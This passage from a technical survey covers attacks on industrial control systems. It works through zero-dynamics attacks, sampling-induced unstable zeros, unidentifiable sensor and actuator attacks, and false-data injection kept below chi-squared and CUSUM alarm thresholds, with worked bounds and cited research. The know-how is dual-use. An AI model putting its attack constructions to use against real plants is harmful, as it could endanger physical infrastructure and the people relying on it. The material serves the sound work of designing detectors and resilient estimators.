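At each sample the hidden motion is multiplied by z, so it dies out if the absolute value of z is less than 1 and grows if it is more than 1. In a continuous-time model the motion follows e to the power st, so it dies out if the real part of s is negative and grows if it is positive. A plant is minimum phase if all its zeros are stable, and non-minimum phase if at least one is unstable.

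If the zero is stable, the hidden motion decays, so an attacker could make it large only by starting it large. In a system at rest, that would leave an equally large trace in the output. Teixeira and colleagues conclude that such attacks have little effect. If the zero is unstable, the hidden motion grows, so even a tiny initial motion is enough.

To determine when this growth causes damage, they define a safe set, the states in which the plant can operate without physical harm. They show that in an ideal zero-dynamics attack the state stays on the line through the origin and the starting state x, and moves outward along it if the zero is unstable. An attack on an unstable zero therefore leads to an unsafe state if and only if part of the line lies outside the safe set. In the two stores, the line is x2 = 2 x1. If the system is safe while x2 stays between −50 and 50, an attack that begins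 at (0.5, 1) leaves the safe set on step 42.

The condition on the line would make a difference only for a plant that can deviate any distance in some direction and remain safe, for example if only the difference x2 − 2 x1 had a limit. Teixeira and colleagues rule out such plants by assuming that the safe set is bounded. A bounded set cannot contain an entire line, so under their assumptions every unstable zero eventually leads to an unsafe state.

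"Eventually" also assumes that the pump can keep delivering ever larger inputs. Suppose the pump on the two stores can change its rate by at most 5 units in either direction and the controller does not react. The attack proceeds as planned until step 30, when x2 is about 17 and the attack needs an input of 5.2, which the pump cannot supply. If the pump stays at its limit, the state moves towards (10, 25) and the output towards −5, well past the alarm threshold of 2.58. The attack would not push x2 past a safe limit of 50, but it would already have broken a limit of 15 while the output was still near zero.

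Wolleswinkel and colleagues turn this into a general test. They take the states that the plant can reach from rest with its real actuators and keep those that give zero output. If all of these states are safe, a conventional zero-dynamics attack cannot succeed. They also find that an attacker who tolerates a small output deviation can sometimes do damage where the exact attack fails, so passing the test does not make a plant secure.

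### Separating the visible from the hidden

A change of coordinates shows why the controller cannot stop the hidden motion. For the two stores, let h = x2 − x1. A command raises both stores by the same amount, so it has no direct effect on h. In terms of y and h, the laws of the system are

y(k+1) = 0.2 y(k) − 0.6 h(k) + u(k)

h(k+1) = 1.1 h(k) + 0.3 y(k).

The second equation contains no u, so commands can influence h only by first moving y. An ordinary controller limits h this way. If y stays at zero, h grows by 10 per cent a step. The first equation shows that the input u = 0.6 h keeps y at zero, and this is the same attack input found from the matrix.

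Engineers call this arrangement the Byrnes–Isidori normal form. In continuous time, its visible part consists of the output and any of its derivatives that come before the one in which the input first appears. The relative degree is the number of times the output must be differentiated before the input appears. When a force moves a mass and the sensor reports its position, the relative degree is two, because force determines acceleration, the second derivative of position. In discrete time, the relative degree is the number of samples before a command first affects the output, which is one for the two stores. For a plant with one input and one output, the relative degree also equals the number of poles minus the number of zeros.

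The remaining coordinates form the hidden part, which evolves according to a matrix S and the output. The eigenvalues of S are the zeros. Wolleswinkel and colleagues prove that the normal form, the matrix test and a method based on the output-nulling subspace give the same attack input from the same starting state. This subspace is the set of states from which some input can hold the output at zero, and Li and colleagues describe it as the control-theoretic basis of these attacks.

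Park and colleagues use the normal form to explain what happens when a controller is running. In the two stores, an attacker can simulate a copy c of the hidden coordinate, with c(k+1) = 1.1 c(k), and add 0.6 c to each command. The difference d = h − c then obeys the same equations as h did before the attack, so the only disturbance the controller receives is a jolt at the start, when c is suddenly subtracted from h. A controller that keeps the normal system stable also makes this jolt die out, but h equals d + c, so it grows with c. With the feedback of 0.2 y described earlier, the trace in the output peaks at 0.33 instead of 0.39 and fades more slowly, but the long-run growth is unchanged. The copy has to use the correct rate, so the argument applies only to an attacker with an exact model.

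The relative degree and the stability of the zero dynamics can sometimes be determined from recorded inputs and outputs, without a model. Schaa and Berger (2026), in *Data-Based Analysis of Relative Degree and Zero Dynamics in Linear Systems*, give conditions under which this is possible. Every linear system that could have produced the data must have the property in question, but the real system need not be identifiable from the data. The results assume noise-free data, a serious restriction for an industrial plant.

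The normal form also extends the idea to nonlinear plants, where a matrix test no longer applies. The hidden coordinates follow a nonlinear law that depends on both the hidden and visible coordinates. Setting the output and its derivatives to zero in that law gives the zero dynamics. *The zero dynamics of a nonlinear system* (Isidori, 2013) traces the history of this concept, which Isidori and Christopher Byrnes developed in the 1980s. For an invertible linear system, the zeros are also the poles of the inverse system, which computes the input from the output. But for a nonlinear system, defining the zero dynamics through the inverse can give a different result from defining them by holding the output at zero.

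The linear test remains useful near an operating point. D'Andrea and Praly (1988) proved in *About finite nonlinear zeros for decouplable systems* that linearizing the zero dynamics at an equilibrium gives the zeros of the linearized plant. The theorem assumes that the linearized plant is controllable and that feedback can make each output respond only to its own input.

A stable zero at the operating point does not guarantee stability further away. Suppose a hidden quantity follows h(k+1) = 0.9 h(k) + 0.1 h(k)³ while the output stays at zero. Close to zero the cubic term is negligible, so linearization gives a stable zero at 0.9. From 0.5 the quantity falls to 0.46 and keeps shrinking, but from 2 it rises to 2.6, then to 4.1. If anything pushes it past 1, it keeps growing, which the linear model does not predict.

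### Zeros created by sampling

A plant with no unstable zeros can acquire one when a digital controller reads its output at regular intervals and holds each command constant between readings. In *Zeros of Sampled Systems*, Åström, Hagander and Sternby (1984) worked out where the zeros of the resulting discrete-time system go as the sampling period becomes very short or very long.

Sampling a continuous plant can add zeros. A continuous plant with n poles and relative degree r has n − r zeros. Sampling preserves the number of poles, but the sampled plant has relative degree one for almost every sampling period, because a new command has nearly always moved the output at least slightly by the next sample. The sampled plant therefore has n − 1 zeros, and the additional r − 1 are called sampling zeros.

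As an example, take a cart whose command u sets the rate at which its acceleration changes, with a sensor that reports position. The relative degree is three, and the continuous plant has three poles and no zeros. With samples one second apart, a cart with velocity v and acceleration a moves by v + a/2 + u/6 between readings. Its velocity changes by a + u/2 and its acceleration by u. If the position is to be zero at every reading while the velocity and acceleration are multiplied by z, these relations reduce to

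z² + 4z + 1 = 0,

with roots of about −0.27 and −3.73. The second is an unstable zero that the continuous cart does not have. In the corresponding motion, the cart swings out to one side and is back at zero just as the sensor takes its reading. It then swings out to the other side, almost four times as far.

For this cart the roots are the same at any sampling rate. In other plants, as the sampling period shrinks, the sampling zeros approach values that depend only on the relative degree.

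| Relative degree | Limiting equation | Limiting sampling zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | z + 1 = 0 | −1 |
| 3 | z² + 4z + 1 = 0 | −0.27, −3.73 |
| 4 | z³ + 11z² + 11z + 1 = 0 | −0.10, −1, −9.90 |

For every relative degree of three or more, at least one limiting zero lies outside the stable range, so fast sampling of such a plant always creates an unstable zero. For a relative degree of two, the limit is exactly −1, on the boundary of that range. Wittenmark (1986) showed that all the limiting zeros lie on the negative real axis, so the false input has to change sign at every sample.

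Shim and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model of two connected masses. In continuous time, the model has relative degree three and a single, stable zero. Sampled every 0.1 seconds, it has zeros at 0.90, −0.26 and −3.64. The first corresponds to the continuous-time zero, and the other two are already close to the limits in the table. In their simulation, the state diverges, but the divergence is not visible in the sampled output.

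An input that grows by a factor of 3.64 every tenth of a second grows about 400,000-fold in one second. No real actuator could follow it for long, so the attack is most dangerous where a few large swings can cause damage. The output is also zero only at the moments when the sensor takes a reading. *Dual Rate Control for Security in Cyber-physical Systems* (2015) exploits this by sampling the output more often than the controller updates its command, which leaves only harmless zeros.

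## Unidentifiable attacks, where the source cannot be found

An alarm indicates that something is wrong, but not which component is compromised. For some attacks, the operator cannot find the source even though the attack is clearly visible in the readings.

The source of an attack can be unidentifiable in the water tank with one pump and one gauge. Suppose there is no noise, the tank starts at its reference level and the controller's command stays at zero, but the gauge reads 0, 1, 1.8 and then 2.44 cm. Without an attack the readings would stay at 0, so there must be one. The intruder may be adding 1 unit to every pump command, which fills the tank, or adding 1, 1.8 and 2.44 cm to the last three readings while the level stays the same. Both attacks produce the same readings for as long as they last.

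The operator cannot respond safely without knowing whether the attack is on the pump or the gauge. Cutting the pump command by 1 unit cancels an attack on the pump, but if the gauge reading is false, the cut lowers the tank from the right level to 5 cm below it. Leaving the pump alone is right if the gauge reading is false, but lets the level rise by 5 cm if the pump is compromised.

### Competing explanations

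Pasqualetti and colleagues call an attack unidentifiable if a different attack, on no more components, could have produced the same output. Write K for the set of components the intruder controls, u_K for the attack and x_K for the starting state. The attack is unidentifiable if there is another set R, no larger than K, with an attack u_R and a starting state x_R such that

y(x_K, u_K, t) = y(x_R, u_R, t) at every time t.

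The definition limits the size of R because a large enough set of compromised components could account for any sensor readings. For example, an intruder who controls every sensor can produce any readings. The definition therefore favours the explanation with the fewest compromised components.

If R is empty, the right side is the output of an untouched plant, and the attack is undetectable. Every undetectable attack is therefore unidentifiable. Some unidentifiable attacks can still be detected, such as the one on the tank's pump, which the operator notices but which an attack on the gauge would explain equally well. Test signals do not help trace an attack, for the same reason they do not help detect one.

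### The doubling rule

In a linear system, the two outputs in the definition can be subtracted:

y(x_K − x_R, u_K − u_R, t) = 0 at every time t.

The combined attack u_K − u_R holds the output at zero, so it is undetectable. If K has k components, then R has at most k, so the combined attack uses at most 2k.

The argument also works in reverse. An undetectable attack on at most 2k components, which holds the output at zero from a starting state x, can be split into two parts that each use at most k components. In one history, the plant starts at x and the intruder applies the first part. In the other, the plant starts at zero and the intruder applies the second part with its sign reversed. The difference between the two histories is the original attack starting from x, which produces zero output, so the two outputs are the same. An unidentifiable attack on k components therefore exists exactly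 when an undetectable attack exists on at most 2k.

If the smallest undetectable attack involves m components, the operator can detect every attack on fewer than m components but can be sure of finding the source only when fewer than m/2 are attacked. In the tank example, an operator who knows the starting level will detect any attack on the pump alone or the gauge alone. An attack on both can go undetected, so m is 2, and the operator cannot be sure of finding the source even when only one component is attacked.

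### Several gauges on one tank

If the tank has several gauges that all measure its level, an intruder who can falsify gauges but not pump commands must make the false readings agree with every sound gauge to go unnoticed. The intruder therefore has to apply the same shrinking subtraction to every gauge. The smallest undetectable attack needs as many components as there are gauges, which gives the following limits.

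| Gauges | False gauges the operator can always notice | False gauges the operator can always name |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

If two gauges on the same tank read 10 cm and 5 cm, at least one reading is false, but the readings alone are not enough to tell which. A careless intruder may reveal the false gauge by sending a series of readings that no real tank could produce, but subtracting a shrinking amount from the reading avoids this mistake.

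If three gauges measuring the same tank level report 10, 10 and 5 cm, and at most one is false, it must be the third. But an intruder who controls two gauges can make both report that the level is 10 cm too low when it is 10 cm too high. The same reasoning then identifies the only sound gauge as the false one, and an operator who trusts the majority will pump more water into a tank that is already too full. If the two false gauges also disagree with each other, the operator sees three different levels and knows only that at least two are wrong. If the intruder controls all three, they can agree on a false level, leaving no discrepancy for the operator to detect.

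### Recovering the state

Operators often care more about knowing the true state than about identifying the false sensors. Estimating the true state despite false readings is called secure state estimation. Solving this problem also identifies the false sensors, since any sensor whose reading does not fit the true state must be false.

Sensors on a real plant measure different things, so the number of sensors alone does not determine how many false ones an operator can tolerate. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove that an operator can recover the state despite q false sensors exactly when every nonzero state would, over time, produce nonzero readings from more than 2q sensors. Suppose some state z affects only 2q of them. The plant could start at z, with half of those sensors falsified to read zero,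 or it could start at zero, with the other half falsified to report what z would produce. Both cases give the same readings, so the operator cannot tell which half is false.

*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) expresses the condition in terms of observability. A system is s-sparse observable if it stays observable after any s sensors are removed. When up to s sensors may be false, the readings determine the state uniquely if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable. The factor of two appears because two possible states may each fit the readings if a different group of s sensors is false, so only the sensors outside both groups can distinguish them. Recovering the state is therefore impossible once half the sensors are false.

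According to Fawzi and colleagues, almost all linear systems reach this limit if the operator collects as many samples as there are state variables. Collecting more samples does not increase the number of false sensors the operator can tolerate. For measurements from a single moment, their condition is the definition of an error-correcting code over the real numbers, and *On Redundant Observability* (2018) describes the general problem in the same terms. Much of a plant's redundancy depends on its physics, so engineers cannot choose it as freely as the designer of a code can.

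Readings taken over time can provide redundancy that readings from a single moment lack. Suppose three sensors on the two stores measure x1 + x2, 2x1 − x2 and x1 + 2x2. The pump command is zero and trustworthy, and the state goes from (10, 10) to (5, 8). The third sensor should read 30, then 21, but an intruder changes the 21 to 24.

| Sensor | First reading | Second reading | Starting state implied by both |
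|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 20 | 13 | (10, 10) |
| 2x1 − x2 | 10 | 2 | (10, 10) |
| x1 + 2x2 | 30 | 24 | (0, 15) |

The operator can tell from the second readings alone that the sensors disagree, but not which one is false, because any two of them are consistent with some state. Each sensor's first and second readings together are enough to calculate a starting state, so the operator can identify the false sensor as the one whose result differs from the other two.

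This vote depends on the pump being trustworthy. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) shows that, for attacks on up to r actuators and s sensors, tracing the attack and recovering the state require the same condition. The system must have no invariant zero when the attacker controls any 2r actuators and the operator loses any 2s sensors. The two stores fail this test if the pump and one sensor can both be false, because removing the first and third sensors leaves the output 2x1 − x2, which has a zero at 1.1. Suppose the first sensor's reading grows by 10 per cent a step while the other two stay at zero. The operator cannot tell whether the first sensor is false and the stores are at rest, or whether an altered pump command is making the stores grow along (1, 2) while the third sensor falsely reads zero.

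These guarantees assume that the intruder controls the same components throughout. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic when taking over a component takes much longer than estimating the state. Exact recovery also requires noise-free data, a restriction that *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) relaxes. The definition depends less on linearity, and *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends it to nonlinear plants.

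### The cost of searching

Detecting an attack takes one observer, whose design does not depend on which components the intruder controls. Identifying the attacked components generally requires testing one set of suspected components after another. Pasqualetti and colleagues check in advance whether a plant allows an unidentifiable attack on k components by examining every set of 2k components. A plant with 20 state quantities and 20 sensors has 40 components, which gives 780 sets when k is 1, 91,390 when k is 2 and about 3.8 million when k is 3. Finding the largest number of false sensors a plant with p sensors can tolerate may take 2ᵖ checks, or about a million for 20 sensors and a million billion for 50.

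A better algorithm is unlikely to make identification fast in every case. In the second part of their work, Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that identification is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*, prove that recovering the state when some sensors are false is also NP-hard, and that checking sparse observability is coNP-complete. A set of sensors whose removal makes the plant unobservable is a short proof that the plant is not sparse observable, but no short proof is known for showing that a plant is.

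Their hardness proofs use a plant whose state never changes. Each sensor repeats the same number, so watching over time adds no information, and the problem becomes finding the fewest errors in a set of linear equations. The problem can be much easier when the state does change. A mode is a pattern of motion with its own rate of growth or decay. If at least 2s + 1 sensors can each recover a given mode alone, at least s + 1 of them are unattacked and agree. A majority vote then finds the correct value in polynomial time, as it did for the two stores.

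Mao and colleagues show that this simple test recognizes every system that can tolerate the false sensors when each rate belongs to only one independent direction of the state, as in the two stores with rates of 0.5 and 0.8. When directions share a rate, the test can miss such a system. In one of their examples, two quantities have the same rate, and each has its own three sensors. The system tolerates one false sensor but fails the test because no sensor measures both quantities. The operator can handle this case easily by holding a separate vote in each group of three, so failing the test does not prove that a case is hard. Mao and colleagues only conjecture that the remaining cases are intractable in general.

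The state can be divided into parts that are treated separately. In an example with four sensors, one of which may be false, a vote recovers one part of the state and a search recovers another. The third part cannot be recovered because only two sensors respond to it. An operator may therefore know some of the state for certain even when an attack makes the rest ambiguous.

A common shortcut is to look for the explanation with the smallest total error instead of the fewest false sensors. This is a convex problem, which computers can solve quickly. For identical gauges it amounts to taking the median, which tolerates as many false gauges as the full search. It can fail when sensors differ in sensitivity. Suppose a tank at its reference level has two gauges that report in centimetres and one that reports in millimetres, and an intruder makes the last one report 10. The total error is 10 for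 a level of 0, but only 2 for a level of 1 cm, because each of the other two gauges is then off by 1. The shortcut therefore selects 1 cm and wrongly identifies the two sound gauges as false.

Converting the units fixes that example, but the physics of a plant can create the same imbalance. Pasqualetti and colleagues describe a network in which the intruder disturbs one quantity that is only weakly linked to the rest. Three disturbances next to the sensors, each less than a third as large, would produce the same readings. The shortcut selects these three instead of the single real one, although the full search would identify it correctly. They warn that large stable systems often behave this way, because the effect of a distant attack fades before it reaches the sensors.

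### Recovering only part of the state

An operator may need only one quantity, such as the pressure at one valve. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (Darouach, 2026) gives conditions under which an observer can estimate a chosen combination of state quantities, Lx, despite unknown inputs to the plant and the sensors. The operator can determine Lx exactly if every motion that leaves the output at zero also leaves Lx at zero. In the two stores with the single output 2x1 − x2 and an untrustworthy pump, the hidden motion is along (1, 2). The only combination it does not affect is 2x1 − x2, which the sensor already measures.

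In one of Darouach's examples, an unknown input can drive the first of three quantities without limit while the output stays at zero. The operator wants to estimate the third quantity, and an observer can still track it because no unknown input reaches it and it decays by itself. An unstable hidden motion therefore does not harm an estimate of Lx if it never affects Lx.

Darouach proves that a stable observer exists only if the wanted quantity, Lx, tends to zero whenever the output does. It is not enough for Lx to tend to zero when the output is exactly zero. Suppose Lx equals the output plus its rate of change. If the output oscillates ever faster while its swings shrink, it can tend to zero while its rate of change does not, so Lx keeps oscillating.

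These tests allow the unknown inputs to take any values, but the operator must know where those inputs enter, and so which components to distrust. An operator who does not know this must still search through the possible sets of compromised components.

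## Attacks that stay below a detector's threshold

An undetectable attack produces readings that an untouched plant could also have produced. Attackers often don't need to meet this standard, because every alarm threshold allows for some noise. An attack can distort the residual without setting off the alarm if it keeps the residual below the threshold. In the water tank example, an undetectable false reading has to shrink by a fifth each minute, but one that stays below the threshold can continue indefinitely. However, such an attack is stealthy only against a particular detector at a particular setting.

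The results below assume a worst-case attacker who knows the plant, the controller and the detector's threshold. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) still makes this assumption. Most of the results also let the attacker read and replace every sensor reading. In *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017) compare planning for such a strong attacker to designing a building for a thousand-year earthquake.

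### Silence, normal alarms and slightly too many

Hashemi and colleagues distinguish several kinds of attack that researchers had all called "stealthy". A zero-alarm attack keeps the chi-squared statistic z at or below the threshold at every sample, so the alarm never sounds. A hidden attack sets off the alarm exactly as often as noise did before the attack. A perturbation attack changes the alarm rate slightly.

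An operator can notice a zero-alarm attack because the usual false alarms stop. If noise sets off the alarm in 1 per cent of samples, the chance of 100 samples without an alarm is 37 per cent, but the chance of 500 is only 0.7 per cent. At one sample a second, an operator could become suspicious within ten minutes. The detector would not flag the attack, because it tests for large residuals, not missing alarms. A short period without alarms is also weak evidence of an attack when false alarms are rare. If the operator normally gets one a day, it takes nearly five days without an alarm before the chance of such a gap falls to 1 per cent.

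*Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jovanov and Pajic, 2017) proves that if a perturbation attack shifts the average residual without changing its noise, limiting the rise in the chi-squared alarm rate is equivalent to limiting the size of the shift. With one gauge and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a shift of half a standard deviation raises the expected number of alarms from about 10 to 20 per thousand samples.

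### How far the estimate can drift

Consider a plant with one state quantity, which changes by a factor a at every sample if nothing acts on it. Let e be the estimation error, the true state minus the observer's estimate. Leaving out noise, the observer's update rule gives

e(k+1) = a e(k) − L r(k).

When the sensor readings are genuine, the residual r contains the estimation error, so the correction L r moves the estimate towards the true state. An attacker who controls all the readings can choose r, so the correction no longer depends on the true state. To avoid detection, the attacker only has to keep r below the threshold.

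Suppose the residual has a normal variance of 1, the alarm threshold is 2.58 and L is 0.5. Each sample can add at most 0.5 × 2.58 = 1.29 to the error. If a is 0.9, a tenth of the existing error disappears at each sample, so the error stops growing at 12.9, where a tenth of it equals 1.29. If a is 1 or more, old errors do not fade and the error can grow without limit.

| Samples since the attack began | Largest error, a = 0.9 | Largest error, a = 1 | Largest error, a = 1.05 |
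|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| 20 | 11.3 | 25.8 | 42.7 |
| 50 | 12.8 | 64.5 | 270 |
| 100 | 12.9 | 129 | 3,370 |

The same formula covers perturbation attacks if e and r stand for the changes that the attack causes. If the attacker may only double the alarm rate, from 1 to 2 per cent, the limit on the shift is 0.5 instead of 2.58. With a = 0.9, the error then reaches 2.5 at most. Hashemi and colleagues leave perturbation attacks out of their comparison because these attacks have a relatively small effect.

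A wrong estimate harms the plant only if a controller acts on it. Suppose that, in the plant with a = 0.9, the controller subtracts 0.4 times the estimate from the state at every sample. When the estimation error settles at 12.9, the true state is 10.3 above its target, but the estimate is 2.6 below it. The controller therefore keeps pushing the state up when it is already too high.

### Reachable sets and the ellipsoids around them

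A single number can describe the harm to one state quantity, but describing the harm to several takes a region, the set of all states or estimation errors that an attacker can reach without breaking the constraint. *Integrity Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* describes the attacker's task as a constrained control problem and uses this reachable set to measure how well a system withstands attack. If the reachable set lies within the plant's safe region, no attack that satisfies the constraint can cause damage.

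Reachable sets are usually too complicated to compute exactly, so engineers enclose them in an ellipsoid, the points where eᵀPe ≤ 1 for some matrix P. Hashemi and colleagues find such an ellipsoid in two ways. The first is to search for a P such that no permitted residual can move the error out of the ellipsoid. This condition is a linear matrix inequality, which standard software handles efficiently, and the software finds the smallest ellipsoid that satisfies it. The second is to add up the contributions of individual samples. In the plant with a = 0.9, the latest residual contributes up to 1.29, the one before it 1.16, the one before that 1.04, and the whole series sums to 12.9. With more than one state quantity, each contribution is an ellipsoid instead of a number.

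For a single state variable, the best ellipsoid is the interval from −12.9 to 12.9, and the attacker can get arbitrarily close to either end. In higher dimensions, the ellipsoid usually includes some points that no attack can reach. An ellipsoid that lies inside the safe region therefore proves that the plant is safe, but one that extends beyond it may do so only at points the attacker can't reach.

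Gaussian noise can take arbitrarily large values, though rarely, so the reachable set is unbounded even without an attack. Hashemi and colleagues therefore cut off the noise at a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The resulting ellipsoid describes the states the system can reach when no noise value exceeds that cut-off.

*Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses the same method to compute ellipsoids for attacks that raise no alarms, then shrinks the ellipsoids by changing how the controller carries out its calculations.

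### What a hidden attack adds

A hidden attack has to match the normal number of alarms, but nothing limits the size of the residuals that cause them. With a threshold of 2.58, residuals of 3 and 3,000 each count as one alarm. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that a hidden attack can make the reachable set as large as the attacker likes, even in a stable plant.

Both kinds of attack were simulated on a system with two state variables, two sensors and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Among the zero-alarm attacks, the reachable set was largest when z sat exactly at the threshold at every sample. The hidden attacks kept z at the threshold in 95 per cent of samples and above it in the rest. Raising z to as much as twice the threshold in those remaining samples made little difference to the size of the set. The set became distinctly larger only when z reached ten or a hundred times the threshold.

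The unlimited harm therefore requires alarms far larger than false alarms. With one gauge and a threshold of 6.63 on z, a value ten times the threshold corresponds to a residual of about eight standard deviations, which noise would practically never produce. An operator who recorded the size of each alarm would notice, but a detector that reports only whether z passed the threshold discards the size.

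Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, show how additional checks can restore a limit. If the operator also monitors the mean and covariance of the residual, the attacker must keep both normal, which keeps the average of z at its normal value, 1 for one output. Because z is never negative and averages 1, it can exceed 25 in at most 4 per cent of samples, and 50 in at most 2 per cent. This gives a finite ellipsoid for 96 or 98 per cent of samples, but not for all of them. Estimating a mean and covariance also takes many samples, so these checks cannot rule out a single very large residual.

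### When the error has no limit

An error that grows by itself needs only a small push, which is why the limit disappears when a is 1 or more. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, consider the more general case of an attacker who controls only some of the sensors and wants to destabilize the plant. Their condition, as Jovanov and Pajic restate it, concerns the eigenvectors of A, the patterns that the state keeps as it grows or shrinks. The attacker can make the error grow without limit exactly when some eigenvector v satisfies the following:

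- its eigenvalue has an absolute value of 1 or more;
- every sensor that responds to v is compromised;
- false readings can drive the estimation error from zero to v.

If an uncompromised sensor responded to v, its residual would grow with the error and eventually set off the alarm. The last requirement ensures that the attacker can start this growth through the compromised sensors.

Suppose a plant has one quantity that grows by 5 per cent a sample without control and another that shrinks by 20 per cent. Three sensors report the growing quantity, the sum of the two, and the shrinking quantity. The growing pattern, (1, 0), affects the first and second sensors but not the third. An attacker who controls the first two can therefore meet the condition if the false readings can start the growth, but controlling only the first is not enough because the second would reveal the error. *Resiliency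 of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) generalizes this to show that an attacker needs as many sensors as Cv has nonzero entries, where v is the unstable eigenvector that gives the smallest number. If the attacker can choose any set of sensors, an unstable A is enough.

A stricter detector delays the attack but does not prevent it. Because the equations are linear, reducing the permitted residual to a tenth also reduces the error at any given time to a tenth, but the error keeps growing. In the plant with a = 1.05, the attacker needs only about 47 more samples to reach the same large error. The operator may see nothing wrong in the meantime. If the controller subtracts 0.55 times the estimate at every sample, the estimate stays within 2.58 of the target, however far the true state has moved.

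"Without limit" holds only while the linear model is valid. The result also requires a system that is unstable without control, so it applies to a pole balanced on a cart but not to the water tank.

Stable plants can also be vulnerable if the attacker can alter commands as well as readings. *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (2020) extends the condition to this case, where the attacker needs a growing motion that the false signals can start and that leaves the output at zero. The two stores have stable poles but a zero at 1.1, so they allow such a motion through the pump command alone. For systems that do not meet the extended condition, the paper derives a finite bound on how much an attack can change the estimation error.

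### Detectors that remember

A chi-squared detector with a threshold of 6.63 never raises an alarm if z stays at 6.63, but a CUSUM detector eventually does, because it adds z − b to a running total at each sample. A steady residual avoids the CUSUM alarm only if z is no larger than the bias b. With a bias of 1.5, the largest such residual is 1.22, compared with 2.58 for the chi-squared detector, and in the plant with a = 0.9 the long-run limit on the error falls from 12.9 to 6.1.

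Murguia and Ruths prove that the ratio of the long-run chi-squared bound to the long-run CUSUM bound is √(α/b) for any stable plant, where α is the chi-squared threshold. Since b must exceed the number of outputs, CUSUM's advantage is greatest when b is only slightly above that number. With two outputs and false-alarm rates between 1 and 10 per cent, the chi-squared bound is then about 1.5 to 2.1 times the CUSUM bound. In their simulation of a chemical reactor with three sensors and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, Murguia and Ruths set b to 6, twice its lower limit, and the ratio was only 1.28.

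The CUSUM threshold τ matters at the start of an attack but does not appear in the long-run bound. At the start, the attacker can raise the detector's total to τ in one large push, whose effect then fades at the plant's own rate. To do this without an alarm, the attacker has to know the current total, which the detector never sends over the network. Reconstructing it would require every residual since the detector started. Murguia and Ruths regard this as an inherent security advantage of the CUSUM, but the advantage is limited because an attacker who keeps z at or below b never raises the total and so does not need to know it.

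A windowed chi-squared detector, which sums z over the most recent samples, lies between the two. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017) tested it in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, using another model of the reactor and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The table gives the average z that each detector permits and the resulting bounds, calculated from their thresholds.

| Detector, three sensors | Largest steady z without an alarm | Long-run bound relative to CUSUM |
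|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, one sample | 7.81 | 1.61 |
| Window of 4 samples | 5.26 | 1.32 |
| Window of 50 samples | 3.59 | 1.09 |
| CUSUM with a bias of 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Memory helps a detector because noise averages out. A single value of z is often well above its mean of 3, but the mean of fifty values rarely is, so the threshold can be much closer to 3 without causing more false alarms. Tunga and colleagues prove that, if the attack is the same at every sample, the windowed bound approaches the CUSUM bound as the window gets longer. They suggest from simulations that such an attack does the most long-run damage, but leave the proof for later work.

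The damage also depends on how the false data are distributed among the sensors. The detector limits only the combined size of the residuals, and some combinations disturb the plant more than others. In the reactor simulation, the most harmful combination caused 163 per cent more damage than one that treated all the sensors alike.

Neither detector uses the residual's sign, so a residual that is always positive passes if it is small enough, even though noise is positive only about half the time. In *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020) therefore test whether the residuals look random. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether positive and negative residuals balance in number and size, and a second test counts how often the residual switches between rising and falling.

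In simulations of a ground vehicle with every detector tuned to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, an attack with a small constant bias set off a simple threshold detector in 3.9 per cent of samples and a CUSUM in 3.6 per cent, but the Wilcoxon test in 99.8 per cent. An attack that gave the residuals a repeating pattern passed the Wilcoxon test, but the other test detected it in every sample. An attacker who knows about both tests can still pass them, but only with a more limited attack. Bonczek and colleagues calculate that over long windows at most 29 per cent of residuals can then be at the threshold. In the plant with a = 0.9, this limit would reduce the average error from 12.9 to 3.8.

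### What a lower threshold buys

Lowering a chi-squared threshold reduces the harm that a zero-alarm attack can do, but also causes more false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for the plant with a = 0.9 and L = 0.5.

| False-alarm rate | Largest residual without an alarm | Long-run limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1.28 | 6.4 |
| 5 per cent | 1.96 | 9.8 |
| 1 per cent | 2.58 | 12.9 |
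| 0.1 per cent | 3.29 | 16.5 |
| 1 in 86,400 | 4.39 | 21.9 |

Halving the error from 12.9 to 6.4 requires accepting twenty times as many false alarms, while cutting false alarms from one in a hundred samples to one in 86,400 raises the limit by only 70 per cent. Adjusting the threshold is therefore a weak way to limit harm. Switching to a CUSUM reduces the error about as much as accepting twenty times as many false alarms. According to Tunga and colleagues, a chi-squared detector can outperform a CUSUM only if its false-alarm rate is around 40 per cent or more.

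The bound also depends on the observer's gain L. A smaller gain reduces the influence of false readings. A gain of zero removes it, but the observer then ignores genuine readings too. Murguia and Ruths shrink the ellipsoid by choosing a smaller gain that still meets a set limit on how strongly noise affects the residual. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) instead chooses the detector that minimizes the reachable harm, and states that some attacks remain too faint to detect whichever detector is chosen.

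These figures apply to zero-alarm attacks. A lower threshold can help a hidden attack because it raises the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 20 per cent, the attacker can push one sample in five over the threshold without changing the alarm rate. The residual in those samples can be arbitrarily large unless the operator also checks the size of the alarms.

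## Attacks that no statistical test can reliably detect

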